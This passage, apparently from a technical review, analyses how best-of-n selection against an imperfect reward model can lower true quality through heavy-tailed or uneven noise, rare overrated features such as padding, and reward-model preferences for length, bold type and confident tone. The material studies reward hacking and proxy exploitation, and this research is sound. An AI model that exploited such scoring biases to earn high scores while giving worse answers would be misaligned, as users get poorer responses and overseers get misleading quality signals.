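These results suggest that reward models have thin-tailed errors, but they don't prove it, because the researchers measured S and the theorems are about the error X. If V and X are independent, thin tails in S imply thin upper tails in X, because a heavy-tailed error would show up in the sum. Without independence, S can hide very large errors, because a terrible response with a huge positive error can get an ordinary score. Kwa and colleagues consider such cancellation possible but unlikely.

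Sample size is a more practical limitation, because 16,000 texts would probably miss a fault that affects one response in 100,000, and such a fault could dominate selection at very large n. The texts also didn't share a prompt, whereas best-of-n compares responses to the same one. Finally, the shape of the score distribution depends on the scale, which doesn't affect selection. Passing the scores through a logistic function would make any tail thin without changing which responses are selected.

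Kwa and colleagues compare their measurements with the 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues. Gold reward fell in that experiment, but thin-tailed, independent error should not have produced a lasting fall. They favor the explanation that error and quality are not independent. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors that these two open models lack. Two models are too few to rule that out, but the evidence so far gives little support to heavy tails as the main cause.

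### Normal noise that scatters unevenly

A proxy's error can average zero at every quality level, and so look like pure noise, but still scatter more at some levels than at others. Normally distributed noise of this kind can lower gold reward, even though normally distributed noise with constant scatter never does.

In an example from Kwa and colleagues, gold reward V is normal with variance 1. Responses with V between −1 and 1 get normal noise with variance 4, and all other responses get no noise. A response can score 4 either because V = 4 or because it is an ordinary response with an error of around 4, which is two standard deviations of the noise. The second case is far more common, so average gold reward falls from about 0.87 among responses that score 2 to 0.29 among those that score 4.

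If every response had the noise with variance 4, average gold reward would rise without limit as the score rose. Removing the noise from the best responses prevents this, because they can no longer benefit from a lucky error while mediocre responses still can. Kwa and colleagues state that average gold reward tends to 0 at extreme scores in this example. The limit is in fact 1, because the noisy responses all have equal scatter, so the best of them need the smallest error to reach a given score. The example still supports their point that zero-mean, thin-tailed error is not enough to guarantee unlimited improvement.

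Gui and colleagues assume that gold reward is bounded and that the noise is normal, with a standard deviation σ(v) that varies smoothly with quality v. They prove that if σ(v) is largest at one quality level, best-of-n converges to that level as n grows. This happens because the log-probability density of a score s at quality v contains the term −(s − v)²/2σ(v)². For very large s, this term is roughly −s²/2σ(v)², which depends on quality almost entirely through σ(v). If the worst responses have the noisiest scores, best-of-n therefore converges to the worst responses, and gold reward can fall far below its starting level.

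They simulated this with gold reward distributed uniformly between −1.73 and 1.73. When scatter grew with quality, gold reward was highest at n = 512 at all six correlations. When scatter shrank with quality, gold reward clearly declined at the four correlations from 0.5 to 0.8, after peaking at n = 4, 6, 12 and 32. The largest drop was 1.94. Since no peak can be above 1.73, gold reward fell to −0.21 or lower, which is worse than the average of 0 from choosing at random. Gold reward declined even at a correlation of 0.8, where the proxy ranked 83% of pairs correctly. At 0.9 and 0.95, no decline appeared by n = 512.

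Scatter that grows at both extremes can be harmless. In another set of simulations, the error was proportional to gold reward, so the best and worst responses had equally wide scatter. When gold reward was uniformly or normally distributed, the gold curve kept rising, because the best responses needed a smaller upward error than the worst to reach the same score.

### A contest between correct and incorrect answers

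The same effect is easier to measure when answers are either right or wrong. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025, *Majority of the Bests*). If correct and incorrect answers have identical score distributions, selection amounts to a random choice and accuracy stays at its starting level.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out how the competition between correct and incorrect answers for the highest score changes with n. Suppose the scores are normally distributed in each group, with mean μc and standard deviation σc for correct answers, and μw and σw for incorrect ones. We can shift and rescale the scores so that the means match gold reward, which is 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones. The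 errors then average zero in both groups, and any difference in scatter between the groups is noise whose size depends on quality.

For n = 2, accuracy rises above the starting level if the mean score of correct answers, μc, is greater than that of incorrect answers, μw. For very large n, the selected answer almost always comes from the group whose scores scatter more, whatever the means. Gold reward therefore rises and then falls when correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones scatter more. If both differences are reversed, it falls first and later recovers.

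The highest of n normal draws is roughly the mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations. To find where incorrect answers catch up, set the two maxima equal:

μc + σc·√(2 log n) = μw + σw·√(2 log n)

Solving for n gives

n* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) )

With a mean gap of 1 and a spread gap of 0.5, n* is e², or about 7. Halving the spread gap to 0.25 raises n* to e⁸, or about 3,000. A modest error in estimating the scatter can therefore change n* by orders of magnitude.

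Yano and colleagues caution that n* is a rough scale for the crossover and not the exact n at which accuracy peaks. They found good agreement between the two in their simulations, but the peak can come far earlier. The figures below assume that half of all answers are correct and that correct answers have a standard deviation of 1:

| Standard deviation of incorrect scores | n* | n at peak | Accuracy at peak | Accuracy at n = 1,000 |
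|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7 | about 5 | 65% | 21% |
| 1.25 | 3,000 | about 30 | 74% | 67% |

In the second row, accuracy has already dropped to 63% by n = 3,000. Accuracy starts to fall once a new top-scoring answer is less likely to be correct than the one it replaces. At that point, most new top-scoring answers are still correct.

Yano and colleagues tested how often real scores meet these conditions by scoring answers to maths and programming problems with six reward models. They had 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Correct answers had a higher mean score than incorrect ones in 89% of cases. In 71% of all cases, they had both a higher mean and a narrower scatter, which is the pattern in which gold reward rises and then falls.

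The value of n* differed greatly between reward models. On school maths problems answered by Llama-3-8B, the reward model RAMO gave correct answers a mean score of −2.8 with a variance of 0.49, and incorrect answers a mean of −4 with a variance of 1.4. Those averages give an n* of about 20. For one of the Skywork reward models on harder maths problems, the same calculation gives roughly a million.

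The 71% figure probably overstates the danger, because variance depends on low scores as well as high ones. RAMO's scores for incorrect answers had a longer tail on the low side, and very low scores don't help a wrong answer get selected. The normal curve also often fit poorly. For four of the reward models, accuracy averaged over all problems was still rising at n = 8,192, which would be surprising if accuracy on most problems had peaked early.

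Gui and colleagues compare correct and incorrect answers without assuming that scores are normally distributed. At any score, the odds that an answer is correct equal the starting odds multiplied by the ratio of the density of correct answers to the density of incorrect answers at that score. Accuracy at the top of the ranking is below the starting level exactly when incorrect answers have the higher density there. Means and variances matter only through their effect on this density ratio.

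### Noise or an unnamed feature

It may not be useful to treat wide scatter in the scores of wrong answers as noise. A reward model is a fixed function, so if it scores some wrong answers much higher than others, something in the text causes the difference. The cause may be many unrelated misjudgements or one unidentified feature.

Suppose that correct answers have a mean score of 1. Half of the wrong answers are polished and also have a mean score of 1, while the other half are clumsy and have a mean of −1. Scores within each of these three groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If an experimenter records only correctness and score, wrong answers will have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.41, which looks like quality-dependent noise. Recording polish as well would reveal a systematic bias, because polish predicts the error on wrong answers.

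If half of all answers in this example are correct, accuracy climbs steadily to 67% as n grows and stays there. The mean and variance are a poor guide to this result, since the formula above would put n* at about 18 and predict that accuracy eventually falls to zero. When n is large, clumsy wrong answers are almost never selected, and polished wrong answers score no higher than correct ones. Accuracy would fall towards zero only if polished wrong answers scored higher on average than correct ones.

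Telling the two explanations apart therefore requires looking at which wrong answers score highest. Gui and colleagues did this for six reward models that gave high scores to faulty programs. Incorrect programs in the top eighth of scores were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs and 13 percentage points more likely to come with explanatory text outside the code. They were also slightly more likely to parse without errors and to contain a documentation comment, but 13 points less likely to include examples or checks.

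The pattern suggests that the scoring favoured polished programs, which is hard to explain by unrelated errors. But it is a correlation from one shared pool of programs. Longer programs may differ in other ways that raised their scores, and nobody edited the programs to see whether the scores would change.

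## How a rewarded feature makes gold reward rise and then fall

A reward model can overrate a feature such as length without making gold reward peak and then fall. Suppose that the score is quality plus a bonus in proportion to length:

S = V + bL

L is the response's length, measured in standard deviations from the average, and b sets the size of the bonus. Let V also have mean 0 and variance 1, let V and L be jointly normal, and let ρ be the correlation between them. S is then normal too, and the same argument as for normal noise gives a straight line:

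E[V | S = s] = s · (1 + bρ) / (1 + b² + 2bρ)

The denominator is the variance of S, which is positive, so whether the line slopes up or down depends only on the sign of 1 + bρ. If longer responses are on average no worse than shorter ones, gold reward rises at every n, however large the bonus. If longer responses are worse on average, gold reward rises at every n when b is below 1/|ρ| and falls at every n when b is above it.

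With a correlation of −0.3, the direction changes at b = 3.3:

| n | Gold reward, no bonus | Gold reward, b = 2 | Gold reward, b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.32 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.51 | −0.13 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.67 | −0.17 |

A bonus of b = 2 removes about four fifths of the benefit of selection, but more draws still help. With b = 4, selection pushes gold reward below its starting level from the start, which independent noise cannot do. Neither curve has a peak, and averaging over prompts doesn't create one, even if b and ρ differ between prompts, because each prompt's gold curve is a constant plus a multiple of the expected maximum of n normal draws, and so is their average.

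Gold reward rises and then falls only if the calibration curve bends. The curve can bend if the bonus goes to a rare kind of response, or if the feature improves responses only up to a point.

### A rare feature with a large bonus

Suppose a language model gives three kinds of response to a prompt. The padded ones are full of confident, irrelevant text.

| Kind of response | Share | Proxy score | Gold reward |
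|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 70% | 1 | 0 |
| Good | 29% | 2 | 1 |
| Padded | 1% | 3 | −1 |

The proxy gives every response one point too many, which doesn't affect the ranking, and it gives padded responses a further bonus of 3. Best-of-n selects a padded response whenever the sample contains one, which has probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. It selects a good response if the sample contains no padded response and at least one good one, which has probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.70ⁿ. Expected gold reward is the second probability minus the first:

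g(n) = 2(0.99ⁿ) − 0.70ⁿ − 1

| n | 1 | 2 | 8 | 20 | 45 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.27 | −0.27 | −0.90 |

Gold reward peaks at n = 8, is below its starting level from n = 45, and tends to −1. The change from one more draw is

g(n + 1) − g(n) = 0.30(0.70ⁿ) − 0.02(0.99ⁿ)

The first term is the gain from replacing a sample of only weak responses, and it shrinks by 30% with every draw. The second is the loss from finding a padded response, and it shrinks by only 1% with every draw. At n = 8, a sample has a 6% chance of containing only weak responses, so little gain remains.

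This reward model is excellent by the usual measure. When two random responses differ in quality, the proxy scores the better one higher about 95% of the time, because nearly all such pairs consist of a weak response and a good one. Random pairs rarely include the padded responses that best-of-100 selects 63% of the time.

A reward model's average error is just as misleading, because best-of-n can make a response up to n times as likely and so multiply the mean squared error by as much as n. In the padding example, the bonus contributes 0.09 to the mean squared error of random responses and 5.7 to that of the winners at n = 100. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) measure a reward model by its mean squared error on the language model's ordinary responses, and prove that best-of-n can get worse once n passes a critical value. They attribute this to errors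 in the tail of the response distribution.

### A feature that helps up to a point

A common feature can have the same effect if too much of it does harm. Let the proxy score be length alone, and let gold reward rise with length up to L = 1 and fall beyond it:

S = L,  V = 2L − L²

Length is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The best possible response is one standard deviation longer than average and has a gold reward of 1. Nothing in this example is random once the length is known, so the error is entirely systematic. The average gold reward of the winner is twice its average length minus the average of its squared length:

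| n | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of winner | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.51 |
| Gold reward | −1.00 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.37 | −0.03 | −1.46 |

Gold reward starts at −1 because a random response is often much too short or much too long. A few draws are enough to avoid the short ones, but with more draws the selected response is longer than the ideal. Gold reward returns to −1 a little after n = 60, and it has no lower limit.

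This proxy also does well on ordinary tests. Its correlation with gold reward is 0.82. It ranks a pair correctly when the two lengths add up to less than 2, which happens 92% of the time.

Gao and colleagues describe how a reward model could acquire such a preference. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the model may learn that longer is always better, even though the benefit stops at some length beyond that data. In this example, gold reward would then plateau. It would fall only if extra length made the answer worse.

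The example also resembles the curve fitted in the 2022 experiment. That curve is quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, and returns to its starting level at twice the value of d at its peak. In the example, gold reward peaks at d = 0.90 and returns to its starting level at about d = 1.78. It follows the curve closely because the winner's average length grows almost in proportion to d, and gold reward is a quadratic function of length. The padding example fits less well, with a peak at d = 1.10, a return at d = 1.68 and a gold reward floor of −1. The resemblance doesn't show that length, or any other single feature, caused the decline in the 2022 experiment, because other mechanisms can produce a similar curve over a limited range of n.

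### The conditions for a peak

Both examples depend on the proxy being useful among ordinary responses, since otherwise gold reward would not rise in the first place. When answers are either right or wrong, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, give an exact formula for the first step. If a share π of answers is correct, and the scorer prefers the correct answer in a share A of pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, then going from one draw to two changes accuracy by

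π(1 − π)(2A − 1)

Accuracy therefore improves at first whenever A is above one half. Whether it falls later depends on the top of the ranking, and A gives little information about that part.

Gold reward can fall later only if the language model produces the overrated feature in its ordinary samples. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a theoretical paper on why trained models tell users what they want to hear, shows that best-of-n makes a behaviour more common if it is over-represented among the highest-scoring responses. But a feature can become at most n times as common, however large its bonus. The same reward model may therefore be safe with one language model but cause a decline with another that pads its answers more often.

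For gold reward to fall, the feature's bonus must also outweigh real quality at the top of the ranking. In the padding example, a bonus between 1 and 2 would rank padded responses above weak ones but below good ones, and gold reward would rise towards 1. Any bonus above 2 gives the curve in the table, which tends to −1. Raising the bonus from 1.9 to 2.1 therefore moves gold reward at large n from near 1 to near −1, but lowers the proxy's accuracy on pairs only from 97% to 95%.

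Finally, the responses that rank highest because of the bonus must be worse than those ranked just below them. If responses receive the bonus regardless of their quality, as in the earlier example with a 10-point bonus, gold reward falls only temporarily. Here the padded responses are all equally bad, so sampling more of them does not produce a better one.

### How frequency and bonus set the turning point

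Suppose weak responses stay at 70%, while the share of padded responses varies and good ones make up the rest:

| Share of padded responses | Peak at n | Gold reward at peak | Below starting level from n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 0.39 | 10 |
| 1% | 8 | 0.79 | 45 |
| 0.1% | 15 | 0.97 | 433 |
| 0.01% | 21 | 0.995 | 4,310 |

When padding is ten times rarer, gold reward takes about ten times as many draws to drop below its starting level, but its peak moves by only a few draws. The peak comes when the sample almost always contains a good response, which takes about the same number of draws in every row. After the peak, gold reward falls more slowly when padding is rarer, and in the last row it is still 0.98 at n = 100. If more than about 12% of responses are padded, gold reward falls from n = 1 and there is no peak.

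The size of the bonus matters more gradually when quality varies continuously. Suppose that ordinary responses have normally distributed quality with variance 1 and that the proxy scores them accurately. The scores of padded responses have the same spread, but the bonus raises their average to c points above the ordinary average. If a share f of responses is padded, padded and ordinary responses are equally common at the score

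s* = c/2 + log((1 − f)/f) / c

Above s*, most responses are padded. Since best-of-n depends mainly on the top 1/n of the ranking, padding begins to dominate selection when about 1/n of all responses score above s*:

| Score advantage c | n if 1% of responses are padded | n if 0.1% are padded |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 700 | 90,000 |
| 3 | 160 | 3,500 |
| 4 | 110 | 1,400 |

With a large bonus, n is close to 1/f, the number of draws needed to find one padded response. With a smaller bonus, a typical padded response scores lower than the best ordinary one, so only an unusually high-scoring padded response can be selected. This makes n much larger when padded responses are rare. At c = 1, n is about 2.6 million even when 1% of responses are padded.

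Padding can dominate selection without making gold reward fall. Let the full bonus B equal c plus the amount by which padded responses fall short in average quality. Among responses with score s, average gold reward is s minus B times the padded share. Each extra point of score adds one point of gold reward but also raises the padded share by at most c/4, which subtracts at most B·c/4. The calibration curve can therefore turn down only if B·c is greater than 4. When c = 2, any shortfall in average quality is enough. When c = 1, padded responses must be more than three standard deviations worse on average than ordinary ones.

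As with rare heavy-tailed errors, results at small n can't rule out a later decline. Dorner and colleagues prove a strong version of this for right-or-wrong answers. For any scorer whose accuracy tends to something below 100% as n grows, and any range of n over which it has been measured, two other scorers match its accuracy as closely as desired within that range, but the accuracy of one then goes to 100% and that of the other to zero. They also observed that on one school maths problem, with answers from the 1.7-billion-parameter model Qwen3, different scorers gave almost the same accuracy up to n = 3 but clearly different accuracies at larger n.

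### Why a yes-or-no scorer levels off

Some scorers only accept or reject an answer. For example, a set of unit tests runs a program on a few inputs and checks the outputs. Such a scorer can accept wrong answers (false positives) and reject correct ones (false negatives). A false positive can tie with an accepted correct answer but can't outrank it, which prevents the kind of decline in gold reward that padding causes.

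Suppose that the program picks at random among accepted answers, or among all answers if the scorer accepts none. Let q be the share of answers that the scorer accepts, P the accuracy of accepted answers (the scorer's precision) and R the accuracy of rejected ones. The chance that the scorer rejects all n answers is (1 − q)ⁿ, so

g(n) = P − (P − R)(1 − q)ⁿ

Accuracy rises steadily to P and stays there if accepted answers are more often correct than rejected ones, and falls from n = 1 onward if they are less often correct. No choice of q, P and R makes accuracy rise and then fall. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula in terms of error rates. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves a similar result for systems that return nothing when the scorer rejects every answer.

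For example, suppose 30% of answers are correct, and the scorer accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. Its precision is 88.5%. Accuracy is 75% at n = 5 and 86% at n = 10, and it never exceeds 88.5%.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that false positives cause this ceiling, while false negatives only slow the approach to it. Their proof of the second claim assumes no false positives. When a scorer makes both kinds of error, false negatives lower the ceiling too, because a smaller share of the answers it accepts are correct. If the scorer above accepted only half of the correct answers, its precision would drop to 81%.

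In the padding example, the fall in gold reward depends on using the full ranking. Suppose the program instead accepts every response with a proxy score of 2 or more and picks one of them at random. Padded responses make up one in thirty of those accepted, at every n. Gold reward is then 0.93(1 − 0.70ⁿ), which is 0.88 at n = 8 and approaches 0.93 as n grows. When the program always takes the highest-scoring response, gold reward approaches −1. The threshold must be well placed, because a threshold of 3 would accept only padded responses and gold reward would fall from the start.

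Iyengar describes the general difference in terms of precision. Accepting or rejecting answers by a threshold gives the average precision of all accepted answers, whereas taking the highest-scoring answer gives the precision at the very top of the score distribution. Either precision can be higher. If the top scores are the most reliable, a threshold discards useful information.

Dorner and colleagues analyze both cases with the ROC curve, which plots the share of correct answers a scorer accepts against the share of wrong answers it accepts, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The curve's slope at each score is the ratio described earlier, the density of correct answers divided by the density of wrong ones. They prove that accuracy never falls as n grows if the curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases as the threshold becomes more lenient. A yes-or-no scorer that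 is better than chance has a concave curve made of two straight segments. An exploitable feature that pushes wrong answers to the top makes the curve flatter at its strict end than further along, so the curve is no longer concave.

Asking a scorer to check its accepted answers again doesn't necessarily raise the ceiling, because the same wrong answer may pass every time. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to 500 maths problems got past at least six of eight language models acting as judges. Iyengar shows that a majority vote over repeated checks lowers the ceiling if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. The judges met this condition on the maths problems but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

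Average reward can still peak with a yes-or-no scorer if a wrong answer scores lower than no answer. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested this on programming problems. They sampled programs until one passed a basic set of unit tests, then used a larger set to decide whether it was correct. A correct program earned 1 point, a false positive lost a fixed number of points, and finding no passing program earned 0. When a false positive lost 4 points, the best limit on attempts was 5 or fewer for all four models compared.

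They explain the peak by differences in difficulty between problems. The models solve easy problems within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where a program that passes the tests is more likely to be wrong. Suppose half of the problems are easy, and each attempt at them has a 50% chance of being correct and no chance of being a false positive. On the other half, no attempt is correct, but 2% pass the tests anyway. If a correct program earns 1 point and a false positive loses 4, average reward peaks at 0.32 with three attempts and is negative by twenty. Reward only rises on the easy problems and only falls on the hard ones, so neither group has a peak of its own. If false positives carry no penalty, average reward never falls.

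## Evidence that reward models favour length, formatting and confident tone

To show that a feature causes gold reward to fall, an experimenter has to show that the reward model favours the feature, that best-of-n selects more of it as n grows, and that this increase lowers gold reward. Each claim needs its own evidence. A preference for bold type has no effect on selection if every response to a prompt uses bold type. As the length-bonus example showed, selected responses can also get longer while gold reward keeps rising. Most published experiments test only which features the reward model favours.

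### Formatting

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) measured preferences for formatting with pairs of responses that were identical except for one pattern. Seven language models answered prompts from a public site where people compare chatbots. The researchers selected responses that contained the pattern and paired each with a copy that had the pattern removed. They used 200 pairs per pattern and counted how often a scorer preferred the version with the pattern, with a tie as half a win. A scorer with no preference should get a result near 50%, though sampling error alone could produce results from about 43% to 57%.

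| Scorer | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Opening such as "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 28.5% | 59.5% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 34.5% | 28.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 38% | 30.5% |
| Pairwise-model | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 64.25% | 47.75% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97% | 77.75% | 85% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% | 80.5% | 88.75% |

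The first three are reward models that score one response at a time, as best-of-n requires. The other three compare two responses directly. All six prefer bold type but differ on almost everything else, though the three reward models all give lower scores to responses with exclamation marks. Another model, Zephyr, preferred the bold version only 37.5% of the time. A feature that one reward model overrates may therefore not raise the score from another, and may even lower it.

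These win rates measure how often a reward model prefers a feature, but not how strongly. When two responses are otherwise identical, even a tiny bonus decides the comparison, so ArmoRM's 98% win rate for bold type could come from a bonus too small to change the ranking of responses that differ in quality.

Tests that set style against quality give a better idea of how large the bias is. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) ran three reward models on RM-Bench, a set of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. INF, a 70-billion-parameter model, picked the better response 92.8% of the time when that response also had the more elaborate style, but only 52.4% of the time, close to chance, when the worse response had it. Accuracy fell from 88% to 50% for FsfairX and from 87% to 46% for GRM, a 2-billion-parameter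 model.

A rough calculation from INF's two accuracies implies that the more elaborate style raises a response's score by about nine tenths as much as the average difference in quality between the two responses does. The calculation assumes that the score differences within pairs are normally distributed, with the same spread in both groups.

Shinoda and colleagues also give an example in which style outweighed accuracy. The prompt asked why leaves change colour in autumn. One response explains this correctly in two sentences. The other invents an "autumn hormone" and is longer, with bold type and several paragraphs. FsfairX scored the second response slightly higher, at −3.03 against −3.05.

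It takes very little training data to produce such a preference. Zhang and colleagues started from a set of comparisons with every example of bold type and lists removed, and trained a reward model that preferred lists in 51% of matched pairs. They then added a few comparisons in which the preferred response had a list and the other did not, and trained again:

| Biased comparisons added | Preference for lists | Preference for bold |
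|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61% |
| 0.35% | 74% | 66% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88% |

Each column comes from a separate series of reward models, trained with either only list examples or only bold examples added. The full data set had 71,600 comparisons, so 0.7% is at most about 500 comparisons. This experiment establishes a cause of the preference but doesn't show that the preference lowers gold reward.

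### Length

Researchers have studied length longer than any other feature. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of a language model's gain in proxy score comes from writing longer answers. They used reinforcement learning, which trains the model itself to score higher, rather than best-of-n. They sorted responses from before and after training into length ranges 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of one). If a trained model scores higher only because it writes longer answers, its responses should score no higher than the earlier ones in the same length range.

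| Training data | Total gain in proxy score | Average gain at similar length | Share not explained by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT questions | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Technical questions from Stack Exchange | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD, a set of conversations | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

The first figure is less reliable because the WebGPT answers written before and after training hardly overlapped in length, leaving few of similar length to compare. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model, the lengths overlapped more and the three shares were 15%, 57% and 19%. Length still accounted for most of the gain on two of the three data sets. It mattered less for the technical answers, which Singhal and colleagues note were already near the length limit before training.

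They also measured the preference for length among responses to the same prompt, which is the comparison that matters for best-of-n. In sets of eight responses, the average correlation between length and proxy score was 0.72 for the WebGPT reward model, 0.55 for the technical one and 0.67 for the conversational one. The training labels favoured length much less, with the longer response preferred in 56%, 60% and 63% of pairs respectively.

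Those reward models date from 2023, and newer ones behave differently. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect answer of similar length, about 170 to 185 words on average. They then had a language model add explanation to the correct answer, lengthening it to 477 words on average without changing the result. A reward model that scores only correctness should rank the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often with the short and long versions.

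| Reward model | Prefers correct answer, original length | Prefers correct answer, expanded | Correlation of score with length, same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.17 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.09 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.07 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.13 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −0.06 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, couldn't distinguish correct from incorrect answers of equal length but strongly favoured long ones. The four newer models marked down the expanded answers. Some penalty for padding is reasonable, but theirs was often large enough to put a wrong answer first. Fein and colleagues call this overcorrection and attribute it to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length.

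The last column gives the correlation between length and score among ordinary samples, using 64 responses to each of 512 open-ended prompts. Three of the four models that penalised expanded maths answers still gave slightly higher scores to longer responses. The two results are compatible because an answer that a model has rewritten to almost three times its length differs from one that was long to begin with. On maths problems, the same correlation was 0.30 for DeBERTa and within 0.03 of zero for the others.

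Pooling responses to different prompts makes the correlation between score and length look much stronger. Its average strength was 0.32 across all the open-ended responses, but only 0.10 among responses to the same prompt. Some prompts call for long answers and also tend to get high scores, which creates a correlation that doesn't affect best-of-n, because best-of-n only compares responses to the same prompt. Many reported length biases are pooled figures and so may overstate the risk.

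### Confident tone

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested the effect of stated confidence by adding a high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3) confidence score to the end of existing responses. The prompt explained the scale. ArmoRM and a chat model that can also serve as a reward model both consistently preferred the high-score version of the same response, whether the response was good or bad. When the researchers gave the worse response in a pair the high score and the better one the low score, the models chose the worse response much more often than they had without scores.

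Few people write a confidence score under their answers, so ordinary hedging is a more realistic test. Fein and colleagues compared "The answer is …" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …" using five reward models and four sets of questions. In 19 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the model usually scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. On the maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version higher only 0.7% of the time.

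In 15 of the 20 combinations, the reward model preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged correct one more often than not. Hedging a correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by 23 percentage points on average, ranging from 9 points for DeBERTa to 31 points for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B.

The preference for direct answers also depended little on whether the reward model could tell which answer was right. On maths questions where they ranked the answers correctly, the four newer models preferred the direct version of the correct answer at least 99.9% of the time. On questions where they ranked the answers wrongly, they still preferred it more than 99% of the time. Fein and colleagues then tested whether each model preferred a "low", "medium" or "high" confidence label for an answer. The correlation between the preferred label and actual correctness ranged from zero to 0.35, so some models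 match confidence to correctness, but only loosely.

Both experiments, like the matched pairs for formatting, show what the reward models favour, but neither tested whether best-of-n selects more confident responses as n grows.

### When a preference is an error

People like many of these features too, and longer answers are often better. In the chatbot comparisons that Zhang and colleagues examined, the responses users preferred averaged 192 words and the ones they rejected averaged 160. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier research in which confident wording raised readers' trust even in wrong answers. If human judgement is the gold reward, then favouring what people favour adds nothing to the reward model's error X.

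Matched pairs partly address this objection. A long answer may contain more information, but both versions in a well-made pair contain the same information, so any difference in score comes from the presentation. People may also prefer the better-presented version, so researchers need to show them the same pairs and compare their preferences with the reward model's scores.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared the choices of four reward models with human judgements on pairs of responses made to differ in one feature. They tested five features, including length, list structure, jargon and vagueness. A language model rewrote each response to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. Because both responses in a pair were rewritten, the reward models could not simply react to signs of rewriting. Three people judged each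 of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority verdict served as the human judgement.

Reward models and people mostly agreed about lists. The reward models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time, people liked it too, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half. The reward models preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time and often disagreed with people about length, more than for lists but less than for jargon and vagueness. Averaged over all five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices.

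Human inconsistency accounts for some of this disagreement, but it can't explain disagreement on more than half the pairs or the opposite signs of the two correlations.

Where nobody has made matched pairs, partial correlation can do a similar job using ordinary responses. It measures how closely the proxy score S follows length L among responses of equal gold reward V. With r for the ordinary correlation between two quantities, the formula is

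partial correlation = (r_SL − r_SV · r_LV) / √( (1 − r_SV²)(1 − r_LV²) )

The correlation between score and length can't by itself show whether a reward model favours length or favours quality that longer responses tend to have. Suppose that score has a correlation of 0.35 with length, close to the rank correlation of 0.34 that *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports for its base reward model, and a correlation of 0.7 with quality. If length and quality have a correlation of 0.5, the partial correlation between score and length, controlling for quality, is zero, and score is correlated with length only because both are correlated with quality. If length and quality have a correlation of 0.1, the partial correlation is 0.39, so score is still associated with length after controlling for quality.

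The method needs an accurate measure of quality. In the first case, replacing V with a noisy measurement that has a correlation of 0.8 with it gives a partial correlation of 0.17, even though the reward model has no preference for length. Controlling for the noisy measurement removes only part of the effect of quality, and the rest appears as an effect of length.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call a feature spurious if the expected true reward doesn't depend on it once the prompt and all the other features are fixed. Both this definition and their measure of how heavily a reward model relies on a feature apply to a particular collection of responses, so a preference measured on a benchmark may be stronger or weaker among the responses that best-of-n selects. They recommend repeating the measurement on those responses.

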